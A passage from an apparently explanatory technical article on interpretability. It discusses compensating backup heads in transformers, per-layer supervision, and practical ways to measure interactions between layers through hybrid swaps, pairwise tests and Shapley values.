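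The name-completion circuit seems to contain more than one kind of backup. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the three name movers, the removal effect of L10H2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and L11H2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But for three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, the removal effect changed by at most 0.02. All three have negative INT, so a negative INT does not show that a head backs up any particular partner.

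### Training a network with less compensation

Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, tried to reduce compensation during training. Normally only the final layer's prediction counts towards the loss. Kerce also made a prediction after every earlier layer and added its loss:

total loss = final loss + 0.1 × weighted sum of the earlier layers' losses

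The aim was to make each layer contribute by itself instead of leaving errors for later layers to correct. A control model had the same architecture and data but no extra losses. Kerce then switched off pairs of heads in the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

| Task | Test cases | With per-layer losses | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a word's capital letters | 8 | −11.4 points | −2.1 points | 5.4 |
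| Matching a pronoun to a gendered name | 16 | −2.0 points | −0.3 points | 6.7 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | +1.15 points | +0.05 points | 23 |

Kerce summarises this as effects 5 to 23 times larger. The factor of 23 is a ratio of two averages whose confidence intervals both include zero, so it is very weak evidence. The spread of the individual effects is better evidence, since it was ten times as wide with per-layer losses (a standard deviation of 6.32 points compared with 0.63). The capital-letters result has the largest average effect, but it is based on eight cases, and a chart in the same paper shows it as −2.7 points instead of −11.4. The chart also shows the control losing 3.3 points on the gender task when a different pair of heads is turned off, so the control did not compensate for every removal.

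Both models had only six layers, were trained on simple instructional text, and used an unusual design that keeps the original token vectors separate and unchanged. The larger effects also do not show that the components interact less, because testing that would require comparing the effect of removing heads together with the effects of removing them one at a time. Even if the method works in large models, it requires retraining them, and a network trained this way may produce the behaviour differently from the one researchers wanted to explain.

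### Finding interactions at a reasonable cost

For an existing pair of networks, the remedy is to measure more hybrids. The table gives the cost for 32 layers, counting one run for each hybrid over the full set of prompts:

| Method | Runs | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single swaps in both directions | 66 | Each layer's total interaction | Which layers it interacts with |
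| Another sweep with one layer already swapped | 31 more per direction | Interactions with that layer | Interactions among the others |
| All pairs | 496 more per direction | Every pair interaction in that direction | Interactions of three or more layers |
| All combinations of five bands | 32 | Every interaction between bands | Which layers within a band matter |
| 100 random orders of swapping | About 3,100 | Each layer's average contribution | Whether a layer is needed or replaceable |
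| All combinations of layers | 4.3 billion | Everything | – |

Swapping each layer in both directions should come first, since the procedure described earlier already includes this. If a layer's two scores agree, there is little reason to look for other layers it interacts with, although opposite interactions could cancel. INT is noisier than a single effect. If each run has an independent error of 1.5 percentage points, an effect calculated from two runs has an error of 2.1 points, and INT, which uses four, has an error of 3. Testing all the hybrids on the same prompts helps reduce this noise too.

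A layer with a large INT is a good starting point for a second sweep. Gong and colleagues developed this approach to find backup heads. In their version of the name-completion test, removing the three name movers lowered the right name's margin, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They therefore measured how much the effect of switching off each remaining head grew once the name movers were gone. A randomly chosen backup scored higher than a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they started by removing three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the method depends on starting with the right set.

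The scores from the first sweep determine whether the second should insert or remove layers. If a layer has a high removal score but a low insertion score, it probably needs a partner, so the second sweep should insert it into the weakened copy and then add each of the other trained layers in turn. If a layer has a high insertion score but a low removal score, something else in the network probably compensates when it is removed. The second sweep should then keep it out of the trained network and remove each of the other layers in turn. This could, for instance, reveal the enrichment route for a fact once the recall route is gone.

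Testing all pairs makes sense when no single layer stands out. Deng, Sharify and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Deep Vision Models with Integer Quadratic Programming*, did this to decide which layers of an image classifier could store their weights with fewer bits. In a 34-layer ResNet, they compared choices of two layers to reduce to two bits:

| Layers | Sum of the separate increases in loss | Joint increase |
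|---|---|---|
| 12 and 19 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
| 22 and 23 | 0.394 | 0.254 |

Based on the sum of their individual effects, the first pair should be much better, but the second is slightly better. Measuring the pairs took about one hour on a graphics card, while measuring all combinations would take an estimated ten million hours or more.

Testing pairs is not always worth the extra work. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions between important feed-forward neurons in two language models. The interactions were largest in the late layers but did not add up to a consistent correction, so ranking neurons by their separate effects was a reasonable first approximation. Whole layers may well behave differently, because swapping a layer changes far more than swapping one neuron.

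Swapping bands takes less compute and suits behaviours that several neighbouring layers produce together. Five bands have only 32 combinations, so it is practical to test them all and measure every interaction between the bands. But it is hard to tell why some sets of layers interact more than others. *Accordion* (2026) compared removing neighbouring layers with removing layers spaced further apart, and notes that the sets also contained different layers, so distance may not explain how strongly they interact.

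Averaging over many hybrids gives each layer a single fair share of the gap. The usual way to do this is with the Shapley value from game theory, which *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) applied to the layers of language models. Starting from the weakened copy, one inserts the trained layers in a random order and records how much B changes when layer l goes in. The Shapley value of layer l is this change averaged over all possible orders, and the values of all the layers add up to B(all) − B(none).

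An exact calculation is impractical. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) counts 32 × 2^32 evaluations for 32 layers, although storing each hybrid's result would reduce this to 2^32. Researchers therefore sample random orders. In *IMPQ*, Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues (2025) lowered layers from four bits to two in random orders rather than deleting them, because deletion quickly breaks a model and makes the estimates noisy. Swapping layers between two working checkpoints should have the same advantage, since most of the hybrids still function.

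With two layers, a layer's Shapley value is the average of its insertion and removal effects. If the gap is 0.80, each layer gets 0.40 whether the behaviour needs both layers or either one is enough. Someone who wants to remove the behaviour has to know which is the case, because replacing one layer removes it if both are needed but has no effect if either is enough. Reports should therefore give the two separate effects alongside the Shapley value.
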